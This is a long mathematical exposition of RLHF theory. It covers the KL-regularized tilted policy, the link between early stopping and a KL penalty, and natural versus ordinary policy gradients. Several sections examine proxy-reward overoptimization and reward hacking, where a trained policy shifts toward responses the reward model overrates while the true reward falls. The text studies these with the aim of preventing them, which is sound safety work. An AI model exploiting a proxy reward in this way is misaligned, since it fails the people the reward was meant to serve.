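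The objective J_β subtracts β for each unit of KL distance, so the path reaches the optimum of J_β where the slope, the expected reward gained per unit of KL, equals β. At update 10, another 0.01 of KL raises the expected reward by about 0.01, while at update 20 it raises it by only 0.005. The slope is very steep near the reference policy and falls from there, so each further unit of KL gains less reward than the one before.

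No policy lies above this curve. This follows from the earlier identity for how far a policy π falls short of the maximum of J_β, an amount that *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls its regret. If π and π_β are equally far from π₀, their penalties cancel and only the rewards differ:

E_{π_β}[r] − E_π[r] = β KL(π‖π_β).

The right side is never negative, and it equals exactly how much is lost by leaving the path. The earlier policy that moved probability only from A to B is at a KL distance of 0.207 from the β = 1 optimum, and its expected reward of 0.858 is lower than the optimum's by the same amount. If π is closer to π₀ than π_β is, its penalty is smaller, so its reward must be lower than the optimum's by more than the right side.

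One can also compare the KL distances of policies with the same expected reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that the tilted policy π_λ has the smallest KL distance of these policies, and that the distance for any other such policy π is larger by exactly KL(π‖π_λ). The tilting path reaches a reward of 0.858 between updates 6 and 7, at a KL distance of 0.125. The policy that favored only B has the same reward at a KL distance of 0.297.

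Maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is thus equivalent to maximizing reward under a limit on KL distance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the problem's convexity and notes that the resulting bound holds for every training method, including those that never use the penalized objective. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the tilted solution to information theory papers from 1966 and 1975.

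### Two rules for early training

Early in training, the variance is still close to its value under the reference policy, V₀. Treating it as constant and integrating the two derivatives gives

R(λ) − R(0) ≈ V₀ λ and KL ≈ ½ V₀ λ².

Without a penalty, λ is proportional to training time, so the reward gain grows linearly with time and the KL distance grows as its square. Eliminating λ gives a rule that needs no clock:

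reward gain ≈ √(2 V₀ KL).

In the example, V₀ is 0.45. After one update, the quadratic rule gives a KL distance of 0.00225, against a true value of 0.00235. At λ = 1 it gives 0.225, about a quarter less than the true 0.297. The square-root rule is more accurate there, giving a gain of √(2 × 0.45 × 0.297) = 0.52 against a true gain of 0.56. Both estimates are too low because the reference policy gives the best response, C, a small probability, so the variance grows as training makes C more common. If the reference policy mostly gave good responses and only rarely a bad one, the variance would shrink from the start and the estimates would be too high.

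The error can be much larger when rewards are pass or fail. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. The reward variance rises from 0.0099 to 0.25 by the time half the responses are correct, at λ = log 99 ≈ 4.6. The quadratic rule gives a KL distance of 0.10 at that point, but the true distance is 1.61. The square-root rule gives a gain of 0.18 instead of 0.49. When successes are rare at the start, "early" means while they are still rare, and that period may cover very little of the improvement training is supposed to produce.

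Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the square-root rule with an exact formula:

reward gain = β (KL(π_β‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_β)).

At β = 1, the two distances in the example are 0.297 and 0.267, and their sum is the true gain, 0.564. Near the reference policy the two distances are almost equal, which again gives the square-root rule. If the reward had a normal distribution under the reference policy, its variance would stay constant along the path and the square-root rule would be exact at every λ.

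Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a similar formula, √(2σ² KL), is an upper limit on any policy's gain if log E[exp(s(r − R(0)))] is at most ½σ²s² for every number s, with the expectation under the reference policy. Rewards that meet this condition for some finite σ² are called sub-Gaussian, because their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The constant σ² can be larger than the variance, so this limit can be higher than the square-root rule's value. In the example, the smallest σ² that works is about 0.56, so the limit is 0.58 for a KL distance of 0.297. The example's gain of 0.56 is within this limit, although it exceeds the square-root rule's 0.52.

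Researchers had observed both patterns in language-model training before these proofs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps in runs without a penalty. The 2022 paper explains the first pattern by noting that a small policy change alters reward in proportion to its size and KL in proportion to its square. That argument applies to almost any direction of change, on or off the tilting path. On the tilting path, however, the factor multiplying the square root of KL is √(2V₀), the largest that any direction can achieve close to the reference policy.

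### From a KL budget to a stopping time

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much RLHF research as a study of how to use a "KL budget". Because the KL distance only rises along the path, a budget K corresponds to a single stopping time.

The quadratic rule gives a first guess, λ ≈ √(2K/V₀). For a budget of 0.5 in the example, this is 1.49, or about 15 updates at η = 0.1. The KL distance after 15 updates is 0.66, which exceeds the budget by 0.16. Since KL changes at the rate λV, dividing this excess by λV gives the approximate reduction needed in λ. The variance at λ = 1.5 is 0.533, so the reduction is 0.16/(1.5 × 0.533) = 0.20, which gives λ = 1.30 and a KL distance of 0.504. A second correction gives λ = 1.294, which falls between updates 12 and 13. The developers can stop after update 12, at a KL distance of 0.431, or make a thirteenth update with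 a step size of 0.094 and use the whole budget. In the second case the coefficient is 1/1.294 ≈ 0.77, the value at which a penalized run would converge to the same policy. If the training reward is multiplied by c, reaching the same λ takes 1/c of the training time.

When there are too many responses to list, samples from the reference policy can approximate the sums. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this before any training. They score the samples with the reward model, weight each one by exp(λr), and use the weighted average reward as an estimate of R(λ). The average weight estimates Z(λ), and λR − log Z then gives the KL distance. Reweighting the same samples for different values of λ traces the whole curve. In their experiments on summarization and safety, the estimates typically settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but they needed more at large λ, where a few high-reward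 samples have most of the total weight.

The KL distance estimated from n samples also cannot exceed log n, the value it takes when one sample carries all the weight. With a thousand samples, the estimate therefore cannot exceed about 6.9, however large the true distance is, and it becomes unreliable well before that limit. If the KL budget is large, a developer who relied on these estimates would think the policy was still within budget after it had exceeded it.

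Measuring the KL distance during training avoids this problem because the samples come from the current policy. With a penalty, developers can also aim for a KL budget by adjusting the coefficient during training, as the early RLHF controller did and as Dong and colleagues do. Exact natural gradient without a penalty needs no controller because developers only have to stop when the measured distance reaches K.

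## Choosing a stopping point when the reward is a proxy

If the reward measures exactly what the developers want, every exact natural gradient update improves the policy, so they would stop only to save compute or to limit the KL distance for its own sake. But training usually optimizes a proxy for the true reward, such as a reward model's score, which gives them a stronger reason to stop. The true reward can rise at first and then fall while the proxy keeps rising, as Gao and colleagues measured in language models. This later stage is called overoptimization, and a good stopping point comes just before it.

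### The covariance rule

Let g(y) be the true reward of a response and G(λ) its expected value under the tilted policy π_λ. Training uses only the proxy r, so the probabilities change as before, at the rate π_λ(y)(r(y) − R(λ)). Multiplying by g(y) and summing gives

dG/dλ = Σ π_λ(y) g(y) (r(y) − R(λ)) = Cov_λ(g, r),

the covariance of the true and proxy rewards over the responses that the current policy writes. If the proxy is perfect, this is the reward variance, which is never negative. Otherwise the true reward rises as long as the covariance is positive, and it peaks where the covariance falls through zero.

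Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.2, while the proxy rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. The proxy correctly ranks B and C above A, but its reward for C is far too high.

| Updates | λ | Proxy reward | True reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.320 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 0.447 | 0.040 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0.451 | −0.002 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.59 | 0.400 | −0.103 |
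| 30 | 3.0 | 1.85 | 0.300 | −0.082 |

The covariance reaches zero at λ = 1.19, so the best checkpoint comes after 12 updates. The equivalent KL coefficient is β = 1/1.19 ≈ 0.84. If training continued indefinitely, the policy would always answer C and the true reward would fall to 0.2, below its starting value.

The covariance is a sum over pairs of responses. Each pair's term is the product of the two responses' probabilities, their difference in true reward and their difference in proxy reward. The A–B and A–C terms are positive because the proxy ranks those pairs correctly, and the B–C term is negative because the proxy ranks that pair incorrectly. A has most of the probability at the start, so the positive terms dominate. As training makes A rare, those terms shrink until the B–C term outweighs them and the covariance becomes negative.

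Dividing the covariance by the proxy's variance gives the true reward gained per unit of proxy reward. This ratio is 0.40 at the start and 0.06 after ten updates. A good correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference model's responses (0.60 here) is therefore a poor guide to how long one can safely train on the proxy.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same zero-covariance condition for a method that requires no training. The method draws several responses from the reference model and picks one at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy score. This approximates a tilted policy whose tilt strength can be changed at will. The method first converts proxy scores to percentiles, so the tilt depends on how a response ranks.

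The expected true reward can have more than one turning point, although they also state a theorem that it has at most one, whatever the true reward is. If we add a fourth response D to the example, with a reference probability of 0.0001, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 1, the expected true reward still peaks near λ = 1.19 and falls to about 0.28 at λ = 4, but then it climbs toward 1 as the probability of D approaches 1. There is at most one peak if the average true reward of responses with a given proxy score first rises and then falls as the score increases. Without a condition like this, the first zero of the covariance may be only a local peak. Developers would rarely know about a later one, though, since a few hundred samples from the reference model would probably not include D.

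### Estimating the covariance from trusted labels

The proxy can score every response, but true rewards have to come from careful human raters or another expensive judge. With a modest budget, developers can sample responses from a checkpoint, have the judge score them and compute the sample covariance between the judge's scores and the proxy's. Alternatively, they can label samples from the reference policy once and reweight them for each λ, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do, but reweighting reduces the effective sample size. By the usual formula, 100 labels from the reference policy are equivalent to about 45 fresh ones at λ = 1.2.

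With 100 fresh labels, the covariance estimate has a standard error of about 0.029 near the peak in the example. The covariance falls by about 0.20 per unit of λ there, so the estimated stopping point is typically off by 0.14, or one to two updates. The true reward is nearly flat around its peak, so an error of δ in λ lowers it by only about 0.1δ², or 0.002 here. If the judge's scores also contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error in the stopping point grows to about 2.4 updates and the loss in true reward to 0.006.

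A consistent error in the labels is much worse. If the judge is partly fooled by C and scores it 0.6 instead of 0.2, the estimated covariance stays positive until λ = 2.07. The developers then stop after 21 updates instead of 12, with a true reward of 0.39. More labels from the same judge would only make them more confident in the wrong stopping point.

Developers could instead compare the average true reward of successive checkpoints, but this takes far more labels. With 100 labels at each of two checkpoints one update apart, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.6, twenty times that of the covariance estimate. The covariance estimate is more precise because it uses the known direction of the next update, but it gives the wrong slope if the update leaves the tilting path. Comparing checkpoints avoids this problem and works for any training algorithm.

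In practice, then, one compares checkpoints that are far apart. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper tests this rule on simulated training curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while in the rest it kept improving. With evaluations every 15% of the run, the rule stopped 99% of the overoptimizing runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing. Stopping every run at 65% of its planned length also ended about 65% of the healthy runs. A rule based on the training loss missed most of the overoptimizing runs because the loss flattened at a similar point in both kinds of run.

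The number of declines to wait for depends on the noise and on how often one evaluates. In the simulation, stopping at the first decline ended 127 jobs instead of 93, and waiting for four declines ended almost none, because the runs finished first. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the evaluation noise from 0.01 to 0.12, the share of correct stops fell from 100% to 81% and the share of overoptimizing runs caught fell to 70%, also from 100%. They drew the noise independently at each checkpoint, but reusing one set of test prompts can produce correlated errors, which they expect to cause more false alarms. The simulated curves were also designed to have a single clear peak, so both percentages would probably be lower in real runs.

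*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested early stopping on Llama2-7B, using a detector of reward hacking to choose the stopping point. GPT-4 judged the stopped model better than both a full run on the same reward model and a run with a KL penalty. The paper attributes the penalty's weaker result to the limits it puts on the policy. Under exact natural gradient, however, some KL coefficient would give the same policy as the stopped run, so the difference must come from the choice of coefficient or from training that departs from exact natural gradient.

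Calibration can also show that one shouldn't train on a proxy at all. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues built artificial proxies with different error rates and used 200 labelled questions to choose the tilt strength for a model that answers multiple-choice science questions. For proxies with an accuracy of 40% or less, roughly that of guessing, the best nonnegative tilt strength was zero. When they allowed negative values, the optimum became negative and accuracy improved, because a sufficiently bad proxy helps identify wrong answers. In a training run, if the proxy and the true reward have negative covariance under the reference policy, the first update already reduces the true reward.

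### Stopping without labels: a bound on the angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where there are no trusted labels, only a rough idea of how inaccurate the proxy is. The experiments use small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random decision problems with up to 512 states. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

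Their experiments measure optimization pressure by the strength of a regularizer rather than the number of gradient steps. One version adds an entropy bonus to the proxy reward and computes the best policy for each weight α on the bonus. The other gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the highest total proxy reward attainable after taking that action. In both, lower α means more pressure. In a bandit, both versions produce the policies obtained by tilting a uniform reference with λ = 1/α, so lowering α would be equivalent to training longer. This equivalence needs a separate argument when there are several decisions in a row.

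For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward and formed proxies by blending the two in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This percentage depends heavily on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often learned reward models fail. But the result does show that overoptimization can occur without a neural network or a deliberately misleading proxy.

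"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" gives a geometric explanation of why the true reward can rise and then fall as a policy is trained on a proxy. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible vectors of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and expected reward is a linear function on it. Steepest ascent on the proxy first moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it must turn and follow that face, and the true reward may fall in the new direction. Every turn also reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance.

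In the three-response bandit, the polytope is the triangle of possible policies. After subtracting its average, each reward is a direction in the plane of the triangle: (−1, 0, 1) for the proxy and (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2) for the true reward. The angle between them is 79 degrees. Steepest ascent on the proxy in Euclidean distance first moves probability from A to C until A has none left, which raises the true reward from 0.32 to 0.44. It then moves probability from B to C along the edge, which lowers the true reward to 0.2. Natural gradient ascent never reaches an edge, so it makes the same change of direction gradually as A becomes rare.

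Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Suppose that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ. Stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × ‖r‖,

where ‖r‖ is the length of the proxy vector after the subtraction, and therefore the largest possible gain per unit of distance. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round.) Up to that point, no true reward within the angle θ has fallen. If the gain per unit of distance only decreases during training, the stopped policy also has the best worst-case true reward of all the policies along the run.

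With θ = 79 degrees, the threshold is 98% of the maximum gain. On the steepest-ascent path in the example, the first segment achieves 100% and the second 50%, so the rule stops at the turn between them. With exact natural gradient, the rule stops before the first update, which achieves 88% of the maximum because it also moves probability to B, so some possible true reward within 79 degrees of the proxy would fall. The actual true reward would have risen by 0.13 over the first 12 updates. The guarantee still holds, but the rule suits a different geometry from the natural gradient's.

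In the original experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The guarantee disappears if developers set θ too low, but setting it high to be safe gives up most of the benefit of training. The rule therefore makes sense mainly when a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed improvement.

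### What statistical bounds guarantee

A different assumption is that the proxy is nearly right for every response. Suppose that r and g differ by at most ε, after adding whatever constant to the proxy makes ε smallest. Let π be any policy one would like to compete with, at KL distance K from the reference. Then

E_π[g] − E_{π_β}[g] ≤ ε²/(2β) + βK.

Paik and colleagues prove this for their learner, which picks one of d predictors at random. In the bandit, the earlier identity for the regularized objective shows that π exceeds π_β in proxy reward by at most βK − β KL(π‖π_β). Switching from the proxy to the true reward adds at most ε times Σ|π(y) − π_β(y)|, and this sum is at most √(2 KL(π‖π_β)) by Pinsker's inequality. Adding these two bounds and maximizing over KL(π‖π_β) gives the result.

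The term βK is the loss from stopping too early, and ε²/(2β) is the loss from training on the proxy for too long. Their sum is smallest at β = ε/√(2K), which corresponds to a training time of √(2K)/ε. Halving the proxy's error doubles the recommended training time and halves the guaranteed bound on the loss, ε√(2K). For Paik and colleagues' predictors, the error comes from estimating each predictor's loss on n examples, so the training time grows in proportion to √n and the bound shrinks roughly as √(log d / n).

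The bound is useless for the running example. The proxy overrates C by 1.8, so shifting it by the best constant still leaves an error of ε = 0.9. If we compare against the policy that always answers B, the recommended training time is 1.72 and the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1.40. But no policy can lose more than 1, because B's true reward is 1 and no response has a true reward below 0. Bounds of this kind help when the errors are small for every response, and here the error on C is large.

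*The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2020) analyzes early stopping for linear and kernel regression with squared loss. It compares the learner with any fixed parameter vector α′. In continuous time, there is a stopping time of at most 2D/ε, where D is the Bregman divergence from the starting point to α′ and ε is now the desired accuracy. At that time, the learner's training loss plus the squared distance between its predictions and those of α′ is within ε of the training loss of α′. Until then, the learner is never further from α′ than at the start. These two facts limit how complex the stopped model can be, which gives a bound on its error on new data.

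This theory does not carry over directly to the bandit, because the proof uses the curvature of the squared loss and expected reward has none. Still, the geometry can matter a lot. In a simulated regression with 100 coefficients, only ten of them nonzero, a form of mirror descent suited to sparse solutions had nearly ten times less excess error than ordinary gradient descent when each was stopped at its best point. Vaškevičius and colleagues also note that the stopping time depends on D, which is unknown in advance. In practice, one would choose the stopping time with held-out data, as with a penalty coefficient.

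### When the KL penalty itself is too weak

A reward model's errors are rarely small on every response. The preference data usually come from responses that the reference model generated, so they provide little information about responses it almost never generates. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to protect against errors on these responses. They distinguish this problem from ordinary overfitting because the data don't show what would happen if the policy moved to responses they don't cover.

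A response with a reference probability of 1/n, where n is the number of labelled samples, has a good chance of never appearing in the data, so the reward model may overrate it badly. A policy that always gives this response is at a KL distance of only log n from the reference, which is 13.8 for a million samples. If the reward model overrates the response by 1 compared with the good responses, its probability under the tilted policy reaches theirs at a training time of about log n. To avoid this, training has to stop earlier, while β is still above about 1/log n. But that may be too early to learn the differences that the reward model gets right. By the earlier bound on the shortfall in reward, the loss from stopping there can be on the order of 1/log n.

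Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, improves slowly with the number of samples n. Even with the best choice of β, the gap between DPO's policy and the best response shrinks only as 1/log n. Their own method, χPO, achieves 1/√n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million halves the first rate and divides the second by about 32.

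The failure also applies to early stopping. Huang and colleagues show that for suitable policy classes, DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward model r̂ and outputting the policy proportional to π₀ exp(r̂/β). Exact natural gradient on r̂ reaches this policy at training time 1/β. Since no β avoids the slow rate in the constructed problem, no stopping time does either. Positive results, such as the bound with ε²/(2β) + βK, also carry over to early stopping. Because stopping early protects exactly as much as a KL penalty, developers need a better reward, new labels or a different training path if the penalty fails at every coefficient.

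χPO changes the path by adding a penalty on the χ² divergence, which depends on the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under the current policy. Moving all the probability to a one-in-a-million response makes that average a million, where the KL distance is 13.8. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With the χ² term the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

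The difference is visible in the running example. If the penalty is β times half of Σ(π(y) − π₀(y))²/π₀(y), the optimum is

π(y) = π₀(y) (1 + (r(y) − 0.5)/β),

as long as no probability would become negative. Here 0.5 is the expected proxy reward of the reference policy. At β = 0.5 the probabilities of A, B and C are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the true reward is 0.68, compared with a maximum of 0.451 on the tilting path. The penalty holds back C because C is rare. It would hold back a rare response that was truly good in the same way, so it helps only if the proxy's worst errors are on rare responses.

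Huang and colleagues compared DPO and χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using win rate, the share of summaries that a judge preferred to a baseline. With β = 0.05, DPO's win rate fell from 55.8% after one pass over the data to 38.0% after four, while χPO's fell from 56.5% to 48.0%. With β = 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one pass, while χPO's stayed above 50% throughout. DPO got worse both with a smaller β and with longer training, but its updates are not natural gradient steps, so the equivalence between training time and the regularization coefficient does not strictly apply.

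## Ordinary gradients and limited policy classes

The exact result needs the natural gradient and a free logit for every response, but language-model training has neither. This section drops the two assumptions one at a time, while keeping exact gradients and a fixed reward, to show how each change makes a run deviate from the tilting path.

### What the ordinary gradient does to rare responses

The ordinary gradient multiplies each response's advantage by its current probability. In the running example, its entries for B and C are both 0.15, so the first update leaves the ratio of C's probability to B's unchanged, even though C's reward is twice as high. The natural gradient increases that ratio from the first update.

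C does pull ahead of B later, as C becomes more common and the average reward approaches 1, where B's advantage disappears. By then the run has spent much of its KL distance on B. At the KL distance of the β = 1 optimum, 0.297, the two methods have reached different policies:

| | Updates | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 10 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 |
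| Ordinary gradient | about 39 | 0.232 | 0.506 | 0.262 | 1.03 |

At this KL distance, the ordinary gradient's policy gets 0.034 less reward than the β = 1 optimum. The KL distance from its policy to that optimum is also 0.034. A different small step size would change the number of updates but not the curve.

A KL-penalized run that converges ends on the tilting path even with ordinary gradients, while an early-stopped run without the penalty generally does not. The penalized gradient is F times the vector r − β log(π/π₀). This gradient is zero only if the vector has the same value for every response, which happens only at the tilted optimum. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that ordinary policy gradient converges exponentially fast when the objective includes an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with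 a uniform reference.

Leaving the tilting path can also increase the true reward. Suppose again that the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.2, so that the proxy badly overrates C. The true reward peaks at 0.451 on the tilting path, but reaches about 0.56 after about 40 updates under the ordinary gradient, because the probability of B rises well before that of C. Like the χ² penalty, the ordinary gradient holds back rare responses whether or not they are good.

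With pass-or-fail rewards, the ordinary gradient also changes the balance among correct answers. Suppose B and C are both correct and earn the same reward, but B starts out three times as likely as C. The natural gradient keeps this ratio fixed. The ordinary gradient increases it because B is more likely, and in the limit the policy always answers B. So training can reduce the variety of correct answers even with exact gradients and no errors in the reward.

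### How slow the ordinary gradient can be

The difference in speed appears with only two responses, a correct one with probability p and reward 1 and an incorrect one with reward 0. The log-odds of the correct response grow at rate 1 under the natural gradient and at rate 2p(1 − p) under the ordinary gradient. From a small initial p, the two responses become equally likely after a training time of about log(1/p) under the natural gradient and about 1/(2p) under the ordinary gradient.

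| Initial probability of the correct response | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

With only two responses, every policy that favors the correct response more than the reference does is on the tilting path, so the ordinary gradient changes only how fast the policy moves along that path. The tilt strength is still the change in log-odds, but we can't calculate it from the training time with β = 1/(ηT).

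Mei and colleagues prove that, for any number of responses, the ordinary gradient's shortfall in reward after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best response during the run. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a single best response and a step size of 0.4. They also prove a lower bound proportional to 1/t, so the constant can be improved but the 1/t rate cannot. Exact natural gradient, by contrast, eventually converges exponentially.

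The constant matters most when the best response is rare. If the policy starts uniform over K responses, c is 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. With a thousand responses, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only after 500 million updates. For the natural gradient, Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound that guarantees this after 200 updates, whatever the number of responses, if the step size is large enough. Both figures are for the worst case, and typical runs can be much faster.

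From a nonuniform start, c can be lower than the best response's initial probability. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C were 0.3, 0.69 and 0.01, the first ordinary gradient update would make C less likely, even though C has the highest reward. C's logit would rise, but B's would rise about fifteen times as much. Exact natural gradient can't make C less likely, because it raises the probability of every response whose reward is above the current average.

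Mei and colleagues show how much the starting probabilities matter, using three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Ordinary policy gradient converges quickly from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the first update pushes the second-best response more than four times as hard as the best one, and the run heads toward the wrong response. From the same start, the natural gradient also favors the second-best response at first, but the best one overtakes it at a training time of 10 log 5, or about 16.

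Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that ordinary gradient ascent with a softmax policy eventually converges to the optimal policy in problems with many successive decisions. They gave no rate, but conjectured that the time to converge could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

### Low reward variance slows training

The natural gradient raises the expected reward at rate V, the reward variance under the current policy. The ordinary gradient raises it at rate Σ π(y)²(r(y) − E_π[r])², which is at most V times the probability of the most likely response. At the start of the running example, the rate is 0.45 for the natural gradient and 0.135 for the ordinary gradient. Low variance slows both methods, but the natural gradient can leave a low-variance policy faster because the probability of a rare good response grows exponentially.

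*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower bound on this delay for language models that generate text token by token and are trained with the ordinary gradient. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V₀ to the power −1/3, where V₀ is now the initial variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the bound tenfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

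The bound covers the true reward as well as the proxy, so a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be a poor choice for training if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually generates. The paper constructs cases in which training on such a reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly raises it much faster. In its experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

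Normalizing the scores to a common scale therefore doesn't make update counts comparable between reward models when stopping early, because the models can still differ in how well they separate the policy's current responses.

### When the policy can only tilt by features

If every possible response had its own logit, training a language model with ordinary gradients would be impractical, because almost every long response has a negligible probability. Real models learn because their weights are shared across responses, so an update that makes one response more likely also affects similar ones. But sharing weights also prevents the model from moving all its log-probabilities in the direction of the reward.

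Log-linear policies are the simplest example. Give each response y a vector of d features, φ(y), and let the policy be

π_θ(y) = π₀(y) exp(θ·φ(y)) / Z(θ),

with one parameter for each feature instead of one for each response. The gradient of log π_θ(y) is φ(y) − E_θ[φ], where E_θ is the average under π_θ. This gives

F = Cov_θ(φ) and ∇E_θ[r] = Cov_θ(φ, r),

so the natural gradient is

w(θ) = Cov_θ(φ)⁻¹ Cov_θ(φ, r).

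This is the formula for the slopes in a least-squares regression of the reward on the features. Among linear functions c + w·φ(y), the one with slopes w(θ) predicts the reward with the smallest mean squared error over responses sampled from the current policy. The natural gradient therefore tilts the policy by this linear fit.

Agarwal and colleagues use the same regression for neural networks, with the gradient of each response's log-probability as its features. Those features change during training, so the regression changes even if the policy's distribution barely moves. In Müller and colleagues' geometric description of the result, the policy moves in the direction closest to the ideal one, in the Fisher–Rao metric, among those the parameters allow. If the parameters allow every direction, the policy follows the exact tilting path.

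Now compare early stopping with a penalty. In continuous time, the run adds up the fits along the way:

θ_t = ∫₀ᵗ w(θ_s) ds.

For the penalized objective, the gradient of the KL distance with respect to θ is Cov_θ(φ)θ. Setting the gradient of J_β to zero gives Cov_θ(φ, r) = β Cov_θ(φ)θ, or

θ = w(θ)/β.

With β = 1/t, the penalized optimum is t times the fit at the end point, while the stopped run is t times the average fit during training. If the reward is exactly linear in the features, the fit w never changes and the two are equal. Otherwise, the changing fit has the same effect as a changing reward, even though the actual reward is fixed. The stopped policy is the exact optimum for the average fitted reward.

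Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2023), in *A Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow for Entropy-Regularised Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, derive the corresponding flow for a penalized run. For rewards rather than costs, it is

dθ/dt = w(θ) − βθ.

The second term makes the effect of earlier fits decay at rate β, as it does the effect of a mistaken reward. The flow can stop only where θ = w(θ)/β.

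### One feature: the same curve with a different coefficient

Suppose responses A, B and C in the running example have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 3. Their rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are not linear in this feature, since the reward rises by 1 per unit from A to B but by only 0.5 per unit from B to C. Under the reference policy, the covariance of feature and reward is 0.60 and the variance of the feature is 0.84, so the least-squares slope of reward on the feature starts at 0.714. As A becomes less likely, the difference between B and C has more weight in the fit, and the slope falls to 0.638 at t = 1. The average slope from t = 0 to t = 1 is 0.671.

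| | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient at t = 1 | 0.671 | 0.310 | 0.303 | 0.387 | 1.08 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.641 | 0.324 | 0.307 | 0.369 | 1.04 |

A model with one parameter has only one curve of policies, so both policies lie on it. The stopped run is exactly optimal for β = 0.638/0.671 = 0.95, so the rule β = 1/t overstates the coefficient by about 5%. The error grows to about 11% around t = 6 and then shrinks, because the slope settles near 0.5 and the early fits make up less and less of the average.

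The step size also matters now. Ten updates with η = 0.1 give θ = 0.675 rather than 0.671, and a single update with η = 1 gives 0.714 because it uses the initial fit for the whole step.

### Two features: the curves can part

With two or more features, the fit can change direction as well as size. The stopped parameters point in the direction of the average fit, which may then differ from the direction of the fit at the end point. If the two directions differ, the stopped policy is not a regularized optimum for any β.

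Suppose a hedged answer earns a reward of 1 whether it is right or wrong, while a confident answer earns 2 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the reference policy, 20% of answers are right and, independently, 50% are hedged. The model has one parameter for being right and one for hedging, so it can't learn to hedge only when it is wrong.

If a fraction p of answers are right and a fraction q are hedged, the fitted slopes are 2 − 2q for being right and 1 − 2p for hedging. The slope for hedging starts at 0.6 because most answers are wrong at first, and the share of hedged answers rises to about 62%. Once more than half the answers are right, the slope for hedging becomes negative, but further training is still needed to undo the hedging that built up earlier.

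At t = 3, about 75% of the answers are right and 54% are hedged, with an expected reward of 1.22 and a KL distance of 0.69. The slope for hedging is −0.49 by then, so a regularized optimum with this fit would hedge less than the reference policy, but the stopped policy still hedges more than the reference. At the same KL distance, the regularized optimum for this model gets 72% of the answers right and hedges 32%, with an expected reward of 1.30.

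The interaction between the two features causes this. If hedging added or subtracted the same amount whether or not the answer was right, both slopes would be constant. Müller and colleagues prove more generally that when a policy makes several independent choices and the reward is a sum of one term per choice, the natural gradient stays on the exact tilting path, even though the model has exponentially fewer parameters than there are combinations of choices.

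### Published error bounds

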